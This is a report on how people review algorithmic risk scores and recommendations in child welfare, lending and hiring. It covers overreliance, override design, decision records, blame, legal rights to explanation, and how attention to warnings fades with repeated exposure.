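Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, measured whether a similar tool helped children. From November 2020 to March 2022, a large Colorado county made the tool available for a randomly selected group of families in a trial covering 4,681 children. Teams of about five social workers read the report aloud, looked up the score if they had access to it, and discussed the case until they agreed.

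According to the February 2026 version of the paper, hospital admissions for injuries were 21% lower among children whose teams had access. The figure was 29% in an earlier draft. A combined measure of hospital visits associated with maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations, a small average change that was only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.046).

The teams achieved this by choosing better among families with similar scores, not by following the score. With the tool, they investigated about the same share of families as without it, and no more of the high-scoring ones. The earlier draft reports that investigators found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited when the team had access to the tool, compared with 6% when it did not.

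The tool used a family's past records but not the current report. Grimon and Mills analysed the teams' notes and suggest that the score quickly summarised the past and led workers to discuss what had changed, such as who was now living in the home. The benefit was greatest in complicated cases. Managers had also trained workers with examples of when to set the score aside. For instance, a child with no history gets a low score, but state law requires an investigation of any clear allegation of sexual abuse.

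This explanation is plausible, but the trial didn't test it separately. The trial also had no group of families whose cases were decided by the score alone. Grimon and Mills estimate that using the score alone would have worked less well than having workers decide with the tool, but they had to infer this from the cases the workers decided.

Following a risk score more closely can also help, so a low rate of agreement with the model is not a goal in itself. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a trial with 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County. When supervisors saw a risk score beside the case records, they arranged more foster placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk and changed little for the others. Later reports of maltreatment fell.

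### How caseworkers explained disagreement away

*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) shows what can happen when a team has already made up its mind. It uses transcripts of 41 recorded meetings about 207 reports in Douglas County, also in Colorado. A random subset of the teams could see a score from 1 to 20. They were told to discuss the report and reach a first assessment before opening the score.

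When the score matched the team's view, the team moved on and no one questioned it. Workers found middling scores useless because they had to decide whether to investigate. One said of a 12, "That's a very neutral number for me." The screen also showed the percentage of children with each score who later went into out-of-home care, but the teams never discussed this percentage.

When the score differed from their own judgment, workers mostly looked for faults in the tool. In one meeting, a worker guessed the score would be 8, but it was 15. After hearing that the family had little history, the worker decided to "stick with 8".

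Workers correctly objected that the tool knew nothing about the current report, so it could miss a recent injury or a parent's relapse. Other objections were mistaken. One worker expected a high score because of the parents' criminal records, which this tool did not use. Workers had received three hours of training, but some admitted they had not read the materials or did not know which records the score came from.

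Eiermann and colleagues found only two decisions that changed because of a score. In both, the team had decided against investigating, saw a high score (16 in one case and 20 in the other) and reconsidered. Across the transcripts, the score had no statistically significant relationship with the decision.

The transcripts don't show whether the workers were right to keep to their own judgment, because the researchers didn't follow what happened to the children. In one case, a team decided against investigating possible neglect despite a score of 19, reasoning that the child did get soap to wash with, "even if it's small pieces". That could have been good judgment about an inflated score or a serious mistake. The workers also knew they were being filmed, and the tool was new to them.

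The timing of the score may explain part of the difference between the two Colorado counties. In the trial by Grimon and Mills, teams saw the score before they discussed the case, so it could influence what they asked, whereas teams in Douglas County saw it after they had reached a view. But the counties, the tools and the researchers' measurements also differed, so this comparison can only suggest the cause.

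### Loan evaluators who could see the model's reasons

*The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025) reports a field experiment in lending on when disagreement helps. Evaluators judged loan applications with an algorithm's recommendation. The researchers varied whether evaluators had limited or rich information about the applicant, and whether they could see the algorithm's rationale. The experiment therefore encouraged useful disagreement by changing what evaluators saw, rather than by telling them to disagree more.

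Evaluators and the algorithm together made better decisions than either alone. Lu told ASU News that the algorithm was already very accurate, so the gain came from a small number of corrected mistakes. Showing the rationale made evaluators' overrides more accurate but not much more frequent. Evaluators rejected fewer good applicants without approving significantly more who defaulted. Decisions got worse when evaluators disagreed with the algorithm too often.

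Noticing contradictions in the algorithm's output helped evaluators most, such as a recommendation to "decline" when the highlighted factors mostly favoured the applicant. When evaluators merely judged applications differently from the algorithm, they disagreed with it more but did not make better decisions. In the earlier formula, the ratio of *w* to *r* is high for a contradiction but not for a difference of opinion.

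Lu and Zhang's *1 + 1 > 2?* reports a similar result from an experiment with a large Asian microloan company. Evaluators' decisions improved significantly when they had both a large amount of information and the machine's explanations. The combination also reduced gender bias.

These results seem to conflict with the general-knowledge experiment in which explanations made people accept more wrong answers. The most likely reason is that those participants read a fluent argument and had nothing to compare it with. The loan evaluators could compare the highlighted factors with each other and with the application.

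### Why some reviewers caught errors

The studies differ in at least four ways that could explain their results.

| Study | Information the model lacked | Consequences | Reviewers | What they saw | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson and colleagues | None of importance | Hypothetical | Online participants | Recommended candidates | Mirrored the bias |
| Gaudeul and colleagues | None | Small payments | Professionals | Grades with reasons | Followed fair and biased models equally, but weakly |
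| De-Arteaga and colleagues | The call and the correct records | Real children | Trained screeners | Score, with a default at the top | Corrected many scores that were too low |
| Grimon and Mills | The current report | Real children | Trained teams | Score | Fewer injuries |
| Eiermann and colleagues | The current report | Real children | Trained teams | Score, after a first assessment | Rarely changed their minds |
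| Wang, Zhang and Lu | Varied | Loan applications in the field | Loan evaluators | Recommendation, with or without reasons | Better than either alone |

Expertise is not enough. Gaudeul and colleagues' participants worked in banking and human resources, and the experienced loan specialists in the threshold experiment did worse than the model. Both experiments described the applicant in a short list of facts that the model also had, so the experts had little chance to use what they knew. Expertise can also fade when the AI is good. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua argues that better AI gives people less reason to stay attentive, so a very good algorithm can lead to worse joint results than a weaker one. Allegheny's screeners had the more specific skill of reading the same records the model used.

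Real stakes probably make people more careful, but the doctors who spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each insurance denial were also making real decisions. Stakes can also push people towards one decision. Both decisions that changed in Douglas County moved towards investigating, perhaps because workers fear missing an abused child more than visiting a family unnecessarily. A loan officer who worries mainly about defaults may catch wrong approvals but miss wrong refusals. None of these experiments varied the stakes while keeping the task the same.

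A ready-made choice is easier to copy than a score, and people copied most when Wilson and colleagues showed them which candidates to pick. But screeners rejected about a third of the "mandatory screen-in" labels, even though the label was close to a ready-made choice and there was an extra barrier to rejecting it. The tool still influenced them. Among cases that met the condition for the label, the share they investigated rose from 58% before the tool to 71% afterwards, though the study can't separate the effect of the label from that of a high score.

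**Independent information** fits the results best of the four explanations. Allegheny's screeners had the call and the correct records, and Grimon and Mills's teams had the current report. Gaudeul and colleagues deliberately gave their models nothing that the professionals couldn't see. Independent information is also the only one of the four that an experiment varied directly. Lu and Zhang found the clearest gains when evaluators had rich information as well as the model's reasons.

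Even so, information helps only if people use it to question their own view as well as the model's. Workers in Douglas County had plenty of information but often used it to defend what they had already decided. *The Value of Man in AI Man* also found that loan officers added less to profits when their interests conflicted with the lender's, an effect it calls agency issues. For example, an officer who earns commission on each loan may find an excuse to override refusals.

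### Designing the review

The following design choices are proposals based on these studies. None of the studies tested the whole set.

#### Record a first judgment

1. The officer reads the application and documents without the model's output. She records a provisional decision, how sure she is, and the facts that matter most.
2. The screen then shows the recommendation, the inputs and the reasons.
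3. If they disagree, she looks for a specific fact that explains why. Either the model lacked it or she missed it.
4. If she can't find one, a second officer reads the file without seeing either answer.

Suppose the officer reviewing the loan file provisionally approves the loan because the applicant has a steady job. The screen then shows a 9% default risk and lists late payments as the factor that raised it most. The officer may realise that she overlooked the late payments and change her mind. Or she may see that the income is unverified, ask for a payslip and find that the risk is 7%, not 9%.

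The third step was included because of what happened in Douglas County. Without it, making a first judgment leaves the officer less likely to follow correct recommendations as well as wrong ones. When the officer and the model agree, they may have made the same mistake, so she should check an important input, such as income, before confirming.

Recording a first judgment does not guarantee that a reviewer will reject a wrong recommendation. The dermatology physicians recorded one too, and usually still abandoned a correct answer when a source seemed to support a wrong one. Recording it also takes time, so an office may decide to delay the output only on some files.

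#### Show what the model has not seen

A short line listing what the model did not use, such as "Not used: today's report, criminal records", can prevent much of the guessing in Douglas County. On a loan screen, the line might be "Not used: employment contract, notes from the phone call". The officer can then see where she is most likely to have information the model lacked.

The score can also help a reviewer decide what to ask. *Assessing Human Information Processing in Lending Decisions* found that a machine learning model handled hard data, such as cash flows, much better than loan officers did. But officers used striking figures as red flags to decide where to look for softer information, a task that people do better. If the screen shows "cash flow fell by half in March" instead of just "high risk", the officer has a specific question for the shop owner.

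The screen should show the percentage risk before the score, because the scores are not proportional to risk. In the county that Grimon and Mills studied, a score of 15 meant a 14% chance of removal and a score of 20 meant 48%. Workers there also seem to have discussed only the score. For a mid-range score, the screen could add, "Past records do not settle this. Base your decision on the current report."

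#### Define good grounds for an override

The professionals whom Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed wanted to know when to override. A lender could give its officers a list like this one.

| Ground | Example | What the officer attaches |
|---|---|---|
| An input is wrong | The income is $5,200, not $4,200 | The payslip |
| The model lacked an important fact | The shop owner has signed a new contract | The contract |
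| The reasons contradict the recommendation | "Decline", but most of the listed factors lower the risk | The list of factors |
| A rule takes priority | The lender's policy requires a different outcome | The rule |

A lender that logs overrides can calculate *w* / *r* for each ground on closed files where it knows the right answer. If the model is right 80% of the time and officers cite a new contract in 30% of the files it gets wrong and 5% of those it gets right, the ratio is 6 and the ground is worth keeping. If the ratio is 2, the lender should define the ground more narrowly, for example by counting only signed contracts.

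The list should include a free-text option, because an officer may have a good reason that nobody anticipated. The lender should read what officers write there before it adds new grounds to the list.

#### Make agreeing and disagreeing equally easy

Allegheny required a supervisor's approval only when a screener rejected the "mandatory" label. This made sense if the county feared missed abuse more than unnecessary visits, but it discouraged screeners from correcting inflated scores. A lender that treats wrong refusals and wrong approvals as equally serious should ask for a short reason whether the officer accepts or rejects the recommendation. If managers check a sample of overrides, they should also check a sample of agreements so that officers can't avoid scrutiny by confirming every recommendation.

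#### Let the employer look for bias across files

No reviewer can see from one shortlist that a model favours a group. Suppose a tool chooses between equally qualified White and non-White candidates and picks the White one three-quarters of the time. After four choices, a recruiter may have seen it pick the White candidate three times. A fair tool has a 31% chance of picking the White candidate at least three times out of four, so she has no reason to object. After 40 choices, she may have seen it pick the White candidate 30 times. A fair tool has only about a one in a thousand chance of picking the White candidate at least that often.

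The employer can collect those 40 choices much sooner than one recruiter can. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases. This would let recruiters see whether they were copying the tool's pattern. But if the pattern comes from the tool, the employer should correct or withdraw the tool rather than rely on recruiters to undo the bias in each shortlist.

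## Recording who decided and telling the person affected

An employer can check forty choices by recruiters for bias only if its software has kept the tool's recommendation with each one. A single case also needs a full record, because an outcome, a name and a time don't show what the reviewer did with the model's output.

### A record of the loan decision

A decision record should let a stranger reconstruct the case without asking anyone who worked on it. It needs the model's output and the inputs behind it, what the reviewer had on her screen and when, every later change, and the reason she gave. Here is an example record for the loan file, assuming the officer makes a first judgment before she sees the model's estimate.

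| Time | Who or what | Action | Kept with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mon 10:02 | Officer | Opens the application | Stated income of $4,200, unverified; 12 files assigned to her that morning |
| Mon 10:09 | Officer | Provisionally approves | "Steady job"; fairly sure |
| Mon 10:10 | Credit model, version 4.2 | Estimates a 9% default risk, above the 8% limit | All inputs; range of 5% to 14%; name of the manager who approved the limit |
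| Mon 10:11 | Officer | Opens the model's reasons | Late payments raised the risk most; employment contract not used |
| Mon 10:16 | Officer | Asks for a payslip | "Income unverified, estimate close to limit" |
| Wed 14:30 | Officer | Changes the income to $5,200 | The payslip and the old figure |
| Wed 14:31 | Credit model, version 4.2 | Estimates a 7% risk, below the limit | New inputs |
| Wed 14:38 | Officer | Approves | "Payslip corrects the income. Late payments already counted." |

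New entries never replace old ones. If the system replaced 9% with 7%, an auditor would think the model had recommended the loan from the start. The lender's statistics would also leave out the officer's correction, because her decision matches the final recommendation and so doesn't count as an override. To detect the correction, the lender has to compare her decision with the first recommendation too.

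With the saved inputs and version number, an auditor can rerun the credit model and get the same 9%. A language model may word a memo differently each time, so the record should keep the memo's text as the officer saw it.

The officer's stated reason calls for some caution, as a model's does. The reason she types at 14:38 may be a justification for a choice she made on other grounds. Her note from 10:09 is better evidence of her own thinking because she wrote it before she saw the estimate. The recorded times show only that she could have read something.

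### The moral crumple zone

Suppose the officer had declined the loan on Monday and the applicant complained six months later. The record would show that the income was unverified, that the plausible range straddled the limit and that nobody asked for a payslip. The applicant could show the mistake without having to prove what the officer was thinking. The lender could search for other people it refused on an unverified income and a borderline estimate, and reopen their files.

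The same record could also get the officer blamed for the system's failure. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, describes how people blame a human who had little control over an automated system when it fails. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, but a moral crumple zone protects the technology "at the expense of the nearest human operator", according to a summary of the idea by EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers in industry.

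One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, after which much of the blame fell on the operators. A valve had stuck open, and the operators misread the state of the plant partly because a light on the control panel suggested that the valve was shut. The light showed only that the system had sent the command to close it.

The label "Decided by loan officer" can do the same to an officer who never had the payslip. A Nevada appeals referee who signs a long draft after a 20-minute review is in a similar position, and so are social workers who use transcription tools. The Ada Lovelace Institute warned that they could face professional or legal consequences for errors the tools introduce, according to Professional Social Work's *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies*.

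The record should include the limits on the reviewer's control as well as her actions. If the lender gives her 40 files to clear in three hours, the record should show that she had four and a half minutes for each. It should also list any document she could not open and state whether she needed a manager's approval to disagree. An investigator can then hold the manager responsible for the workload and the supplier responsible for a faulty calculation. The reviewer remains responsible if the payslip was on her screen, she had time to read it, and she pressed "confirm" anyway.

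A log this detailed also lets managers monitor staff. If they rank officers by speed, or by how long the reasons panel stays open, officers will learn to produce good numbers. A lender should therefore decide in advance who may look at the log and for what purpose.

### Who people hold responsible

Experiments suggest that the fear of unfair blame is justified. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) gave about 1,800 people, across four studies, a story about a two-member bank team that processes loans and makes a mistake. The second member was either a person or an AI, and the story didn't reveal who had caused the mistake. Participants rated the human employee's responsibility on a 100-point scale.

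People always assigned the employee more of the responsibility when the partner was an AI, by 7 to 14 points. In one study the rating rose from 51 to 66 for irresponsible lending and from 54 to 65 for a mere filing error. People who imagined being the employee in a case of discrimination also rated themselves more responsible when the partner was an AI, with ratings rising from 41 to 48 in one study and from 45 to 56 in another.

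Nyilasy and colleagues think the reason is that people see an AI as having less freedom to act differently, and their measurements fit this. However, the stories were imaginary, and the researchers didn't register their plans in advance. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, a 2025 experiment, people held decision-makers more responsible for following an AI's advice than for following a human's, but didn't punish them more. Ratings of blame may therefore exaggerate what happens to an officer in practice.

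Reviewers may feel less responsible while they are still deciding. In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) asked 200 people whether each of twelve cars was worth more than $15,000. Participants answered, saw a model's advice and could then change their answers. About half also saw how much each feature of the car had moved the model's estimate. The researchers had tampered with the model's inputs so that it was right only half the time.

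People who found the model's reasoning clear trusted the model more and assigned it more responsibility. People with either attitude were more likely to abandon a correct answer for wrong advice. Clarity also had a direct benefit, but the harm from greater trust and assigned responsibility outweighed it. Matschak and colleagues conclude that explanations can shift responsibility towards the AI and encourage overreliance.

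The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds, because the researchers randomised only who saw explanations. Seeing an explanation had a correlation of about 0.1 with both holding the AI responsible and harmful switches. In a group of 200, chance alone could easily produce correlations that small. The stronger results come from comparing people who happened to find the model clear with people who didn't. Participants also answered the responsibility questions after judging the cars, so some may have called the AI responsible because they had already followed it.

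The findings from the loan stories and the car task could both apply to the same officer. Participants in the car task never learned whether their answers were correct, while the loan stories began with a harmful mistake. She might feel that she shares the decision with the model when she presses "confirm", then learn after a complaint that everyone else thinks the decision was hers.

### Does accountability make reviewers check more?

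BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes a hiring experiment in which stressing that participants were responsible for the final decision didn't help, but showing them ratings on several factors instead of one overall score did. Matschak and colleagues suggest a similar reminder, an on-screen line such as "Final decision authority remains with you", but they didn't test it.

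Expecting to answer to someone may work better than a reminder. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, automation bias seems to vary with accountability, the task and the interface. Much of the early evidence comes from aviation. In *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996) found less of the bias among people who saw themselves as accountable. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found that participants in a simulated flight task made fewer errors caused by automation bias when they were made accountable for their accuracy or overall performance. Wilkins, who reviews this research in an Arizona State University thesis, points out that most work on accountability concerns people dealing with other people, so the findings may not carry over to machines.

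The evidence on professional pilots is less clear. *Automation Bias*, a study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, found that imposing accountability on them had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation against other instruments more often and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful to begin with.

Accountability may matter most when the tool is unreliable. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* reports a simulated combat task in which 52 students identified targets. Students whose aid was right 60% of the time made more errors than those whose aid was right 80% of the time, but the difference disappeared among students who were accountable for their performance.

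Pay affects overreliance on AI more than a sentence on a screen does. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) argues that overreliance comes partly from the incentives built into the usual way of working with AI, not just from a weakness in the person. In an experiment with 180 people, changing the incentives reduced overreliance and improved the joint results of people and AI.

None of these studies followed loan officers, caseworkers or recruiters through months of real decisions. But together they suggest that a lender should have managers review a few randomly chosen files with each officer and ask how she checked them. The record makes this possible because the manager can see which documents the officer opened before agreeing with the model.

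#### When keeping the record discourages corrections

A badly designed record can make human review less effective. In *Bias in the Loop*, people who had to type in the correct value whenever they flagged an AI's error made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong suggestions. The study also tested a bonus for accuracy, but participants' existing attitudes to AI predicted their performance best, with sceptics catching more errors.

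The loan record avoids some of this work. The officer can flag the income with one click, and the software can read $5,200 from the payslip and ask her to confirm it. The times and old values need no typing, so she should have to write only the reason.

#### Officers who would rather not know

Incentives can also make reviewers avoid information. In *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), participants acted as loan officers and used an AI's predictions of default to decide on real $10,000 loans from a private US lender. According to Chan's 2025 trial registration, they decided whether to approve both of two loans or only one. Some participants had bonuses that depended on repayment, while others had pay that didn't.

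Participants were more likely to override the AI's profit-maximising recommendation when explanations revealed that the AI penalised non-White or female borrowers. But participants whose bonuses depended on repayment wanted the predictions and avoided the explanations. This avoidance faded when the explanations looked purely financial or when the borrowers' demographics were hidden. Chan says this is consistent with wilful ignorance, since people who don't open the explanation can take the profitable option without facing the discrimination behind it.

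In a secondary experiment, participants undervalued explanations even when the explanations gave them new information and would have made their decisions more accurate. So a reviewer who skips an explanation isn't necessarily hiding something.

This is a reason for the lender not to put the model's reasons behind an optional click, especially if it pays officers according to repayments. The lender should also record whether the reasons were on the screen when the officer decided. If she later says she didn't know the model counted gender, the record will show whether she could have known and whether the lender's design let her avoid finding out.

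### What a human name does to the person affected

Applicants and claimants see attribution cues too, such as a letter that begins "Our loan officer has reviewed your application". *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) tested such a cue on 130 customers of a large German savings bank. The customers decided whether to invest €100 in each of ten personal loans, with a chance of a real payout, and then decided again after receiving advice.

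The researchers told one group that the advice came from an AI. They told a second group that it came from a banker who had worked with an AI, which was true because bankers had seen the AI's advice and made the final decision. A third group received the same joint advice, but the researchers told them only that it came from a banker.

Customers followed the advice 15.5 percentage points more often when they knew a banker had worked with the AI than when it came from the AI alone, after adjusting for differences in the advice. On the four loans where the advice was identical, they followed it 79% of the time with the banker and 68% without. Mentioning the AI alongside the banker made no significant difference, so customers weren't following the advice more often because they thought two advisers were better than one. Knowing about the banker raised the rate by 21 points for riskier loans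 but had no statistically significant effect for safer ones.

In an online follow-up with 100 people, the two kinds of advice were identical, and everyone learned that the advice was right about 70% of the time. The results suggested that the banker's involvement made people more comfortable with the advice, not that it made them expect greater accuracy.

Greater trust benefited the bank's customers because the advice was good and the bankers hadn't made it worse. Yang and colleagues warn that such trust could hurt people if the AI were unreliable. It might also discourage a refused applicant from challenging a decision that an officer barely looked at, though the experiment concerned investment advice and didn't test refusals.

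People affected by decisions care whether the check happened. The table comes from the survey of English carers cited earlier in the discussion of labels, *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools* (Meers, Leishman and colleagues, 2026). It shows the percentage of carers who agreed with a statement about the needs assessment minus the percentage who disagreed.

| The process | Handwritten notes | AI notes, checked | AI notes, not checked |
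|---|---|---|---|
| Gave enough information for a fair decision | 38.6 | 42.9 | −14.2 |
| Was transparent | 35.4 | 41.1 | −20.0 |
| Treated the client as a person | 52.8 | 27.3 | −17.2 |
| Respected privacy | 52.5 | 15.3 | −2.8 |
| Gave the client enough control | 18.1 | 5.6 | −43.7 |

Checked AI notes scored slightly higher than handwritten ones on information and transparency, but the differences weren't statistically significant. The large drop in the last column was significant, but the story for that group stated that the social worker hadn't checked the summary. Few councils would write that in a letter, and a client normally sees only a claim that somebody reviewed the notes.

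A council could use its log to keep statements about human review accurate. Its software would print "checked by your social worker" only if the log shows that she opened the transcript, and otherwise "your social worker read this summary but did not compare it with the recording". Many carers who were cautiously positive about the tools also wanted the client to receive the summary and correct it.

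### Which explanations help applicants find errors

An applicant can correct a decision only if she can tell that something is wrong with it. *Credit where credit is due* (Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues, 2025), published by the UK's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, tested which explanations help. In the experiment, 8,860 UK adults were asked to imagine being the applicant in five credit decisions made with the help of an algorithm, and to accept or challenge each one. They earned money for correct answers.

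Two decisions were right, and three wrongly refused the applicant. In one refusal, the algorithm's data included a debt collection account that the applicant didn't have. In another, the algorithm refused someone with an income of £180,000 based only on debt collection accounts. In the third, it didn't factor in an applicant's income of £280,000.

Each participant saw one of four explanations. A data list showed everything available to the algorithm, including what it hadn't used, with the source of each item and the average for past applicants. A factor list showed only what the algorithm had used, how important each item was and which way it pushed the decision. The other two combined parts of both lists, and one of them also gave the exact rule.

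| | Data list | Factor list | Combination | Combination and rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challenged the false debt record | 92% | 94% | 95% | 93% |
| Challenged the reliance on one factor | 77% | 71% | 71% | 59% |
| Challenged the ignored income | 51% | 40% | 36% | 31% |
| Correct answers, all five decisions | 82% | 79% | 78% | 75% |
| Felt confident about challenging a wrong decision | 72% | 78% | 76% | 76% |

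Most people caught the false record regardless of what they were shown. Showing the exact rule did the most harm when the rule itself was the problem. Belton and colleagues suggest that people who saw how the algorithm worked checked whether the lender had followed the algorithm's logic and stopped asking whether that logic made sense. More than 90% of people in every group accepted the two correct decisions, so the data list didn't simply make people suspicious of every decision.

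People were also more confident with the explanations that helped them less. A lender that chose its letter by asking applicants which they found most helpful could easily pick the wrong one.

Errors were easier to find in this experiment than they usually are, because participants saw the applicant's true details beside the explanation and knew that the algorithm could be wrong. Every group received an explanation, so the experiment doesn't show that any of the four explanations is better than none. Two of the "errors" were also matters of judgment, because a lender could reasonably worry about a high earner with debts in collection. The researchers labelled those refusals wrong because they didn't match a simplified model's prediction.

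### Rights to an explanation

EU and US law give some people a right to reasons for a decision, but the rights differ in when they apply and what they require.

| Right | Who can use it | What she receives | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15 | A person subject to a solely automated decision | Meaningful information about the logic involved | In force |
| AI Act, Article 86 | A person seriously affected by a decision based on a high-risk system's output, even if a human made it | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Applies from 2 August 2026, but with a gap until 2 December 2027 |
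| Equal Credit Opportunity Act (US) | A refused credit applicant | The specific principal reasons | In force |

#### The Dun & Bradstreet Austria judgment

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, February 2025), the Court of Justice explained what "meaningful information" means. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing about €10 a month because an automated credit assessment rated her a poor risk. She wanted to know how the assessment had produced that result.

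The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to her data. A complex formula wouldn't be enough, because she couldn't understand it. The court suggested it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. If a company objects that this would reveal trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to the regulator or the court, which then weighs the company's interests against hers.

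This right applies only if the decision is automated. Since the SCHUFA case, a score can itself count as the decision if the lender relies heavily on it, even though the lender might argue that its officer decides. A good record would help settle the dispute by showing how often officers depart from the score.

#### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 covers cases where a person actually makes the decision. If the decision has legal or similarly serious effects on someone who thinks it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask the deployer for a clear explanation. The article applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

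It is unclear whether the right in Article 86 applies yet. The 2026 amendments postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so on its wording it should have applied since 2 August 2026. But the rules that classify a system as high-risk are in one of the postponed sections, so a lender could argue that until 2 December 2027 no credit model is legally "high-risk" and nobody can use the right. An applicant could answer that Article 86 refers directly to the Act's list of uses, which already exists. Until a court decides, a cautious lender would keep the records it needs to answer a request under Article 86.

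#### Adverse-action notices

For decades, American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its rules, a lender generally has 30 days from receiving a complete application to tell the applicant its decision. If it refuses, it must give the main reasons or tell the applicant they can ask for them. "You did not reach the required score" isn't specific enough. The reasons must be the ones the lender actually used, and the duty is the same whether a person, a formula or a neural network made the decision.

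The notice doesn't have to mention AI, so an applicant may learn that her debts were too high without learning that the lender used a model to assess them. It also doesn't have to list the data behind each reason, though a separate law entitles her to a copy of a credit report that the lender relied on. Employers have a comparable duty only when they use a background report from an outside company, so the duty doesn't cover a ranking by the employer's own software.

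### A letter the applicant can use

Suppose the officer had declined the loan on Monday. The record would let the lender write a letter like this:

"We used a monthly income of $4,200, which you gave us and we did not check, and two missed card payments, which a credit agency reported. We did not look at your employment contract. Is anything here wrong or missing? A model used your income, debts and payment history to estimate a 9% chance that you would stop paying. Our limit is 8%. The missed payments raised the estimate most. The estimate would have been under the limit if your income had been $4,800 or more. Sam Reyes, a loan officer, made the decision after reading the estimate. You can send us a correction and ask a different officer to decide again."

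The letter lists the data first because the data list worked best in the experiment by Belton and colleagues, and it places its question before any of the model's logic. The income of $4,800 is the kind of comparison the Court of Justice suggested. Including it carries some risk, because it reveals part of the rule, and an applicant may think about how to reach $4,800 instead of whether one missed payment belongs to somebody else. But the woman in the loan file earns $5,200, so she would know immediately that her typing mistake was the reason she was refused the loan, and which document to send.

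## Keeping signals noticed after long use

A loan officer in her first week may ask for a payslip when she sees "unverified" beside an applicant's income. After several thousand files, she may barely notice the word. This effect, called habituation, can make a signal ineffective even if it worked well when it was new.

### How a signal fades

Vance, Jenkins and colleagues describe how people come to pay less attention to repeated warnings in *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018). The first time someone sees a warning, her brain forms a mental model of it. Her brain then unconsciously compares later warnings with that model and responds less when they match. A warning that looks different gets her attention again. The model also fades when she doesn't see the warning for a while, so some of her attention returns.

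The best long-run evidence comes from two experiments on computer security. In the first, 15 people spent about half an hour a day in a brain scanner for five days while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. Each day they saw 40 security warnings four times each, mixed with pictures of ordinary software. Half of the warnings always looked the same, while the others changed each time they appeared, for example by turning red or zooming in.

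Activity in visual areas of the brain fell as the warnings repeated, and people looked at fewer parts of the screen. The average number of fixations (moments when the eyes rest on one spot) fell from 9.1 on the first day to 7.35 on the fifth. Within a day, each repeat lowered the number by about a quarter of a fixation, for a total drop of about three-quarters between the first showing and the fourth. People regained about 0.37 overnight, roughly half of what they had lost, and then the decline began again. Attention to the changing warnings fell more slowly but recovered no better overnight.

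The second experiment measured behavior. Every weekday for three weeks, 102 students downloaded and ranked phone apps from a store the researchers had built. A screen listed the permissions each app requested, and the researchers told the students to reject any app that requested one of four permissions, such as permission to delete their photos. The students saw about five of these screens a day, and 37% of the screens included a forbidden permission.

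| Permission screen | Forbidden apps rejected at the start | After three weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Same look every time (55 students) | 87% | 55% |
| Changing look (47 students) | 87% | 76% |

The 21-point gap at the end is good evidence of habituation, because students in both groups had the same instructions and could install forbidden apps without harm, so only the look of the screen differed. The 11-point fall in the second group could have other causes, such as students learning that nothing bad happened when they installed a forbidden app. A day or more without warnings roughly doubled the odds that a student would reject a forbidden app, but this result would narrowly miss statistical significance on a two-sided test.

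### What else looks like habituation

Suppose a lender's officers opened the details behind a warning in 60% of files in January and 20% in June. Habituation is one of at least four possible explanations, and each needs a different remedy.

| Explanation | Why the officer responds less | What might restore her response |
|---|---|---|
| Habituation | She no longer notices the warning | A new look, or some days without it |
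| Justified trust | She has learned that the model is usually right | Evidence that the model has become less accurate |
| Learned distrust | She has learned that the warning is usually a false alarm | Fewer false alarms |
| Clicking out of habit | She closes the warning before she has read it | A different action to close it |

An officer who checks an AI's output less because it is almost always right may be using time sensibly and making good decisions, at least until the AI gets worse. Dell'Acqua argued that better AI can make people pay less attention. He based the argument on a formal model in which people prefer to avoid effort, and tested it with 181 professional recruiters who each reviewed 44 résumés.

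People also learn to distrust signals through experience. In *A longitudinal approach for understanding algorithm use*, 401 people made financial predictions over 18 days and tended to use an algorithm's advice less when it was inaccurate. One hospital worker interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* said "we don't rely on those alerts, so there's no fatigue involved there". A brighter colour would not make that worker rely on the alerts.

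People can keep clicking out of habit even when a message changes. Vance and colleagues cite an experiment in which people saw the same dialogue box many times in quick succession, and only 14% immediately noticed when its text changed. In another experiment, people in risky situations ignored a warning less often when its buttons appeared in random positions.

These causes can be hard to separate even in an experiment. Zhang, Tong and colleagues asked 47 people to identify someone's occupation from a short biography, 50 times, with help from a model that was wrong once in every five biographies (*Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?*, 2023). Among people who did all 50 in one sitting, the fitted trend in overreliance rose by about 13 percentage points from the first block of five biographies to the last. The time they spent on each biography fell from about 24 seconds to 10.

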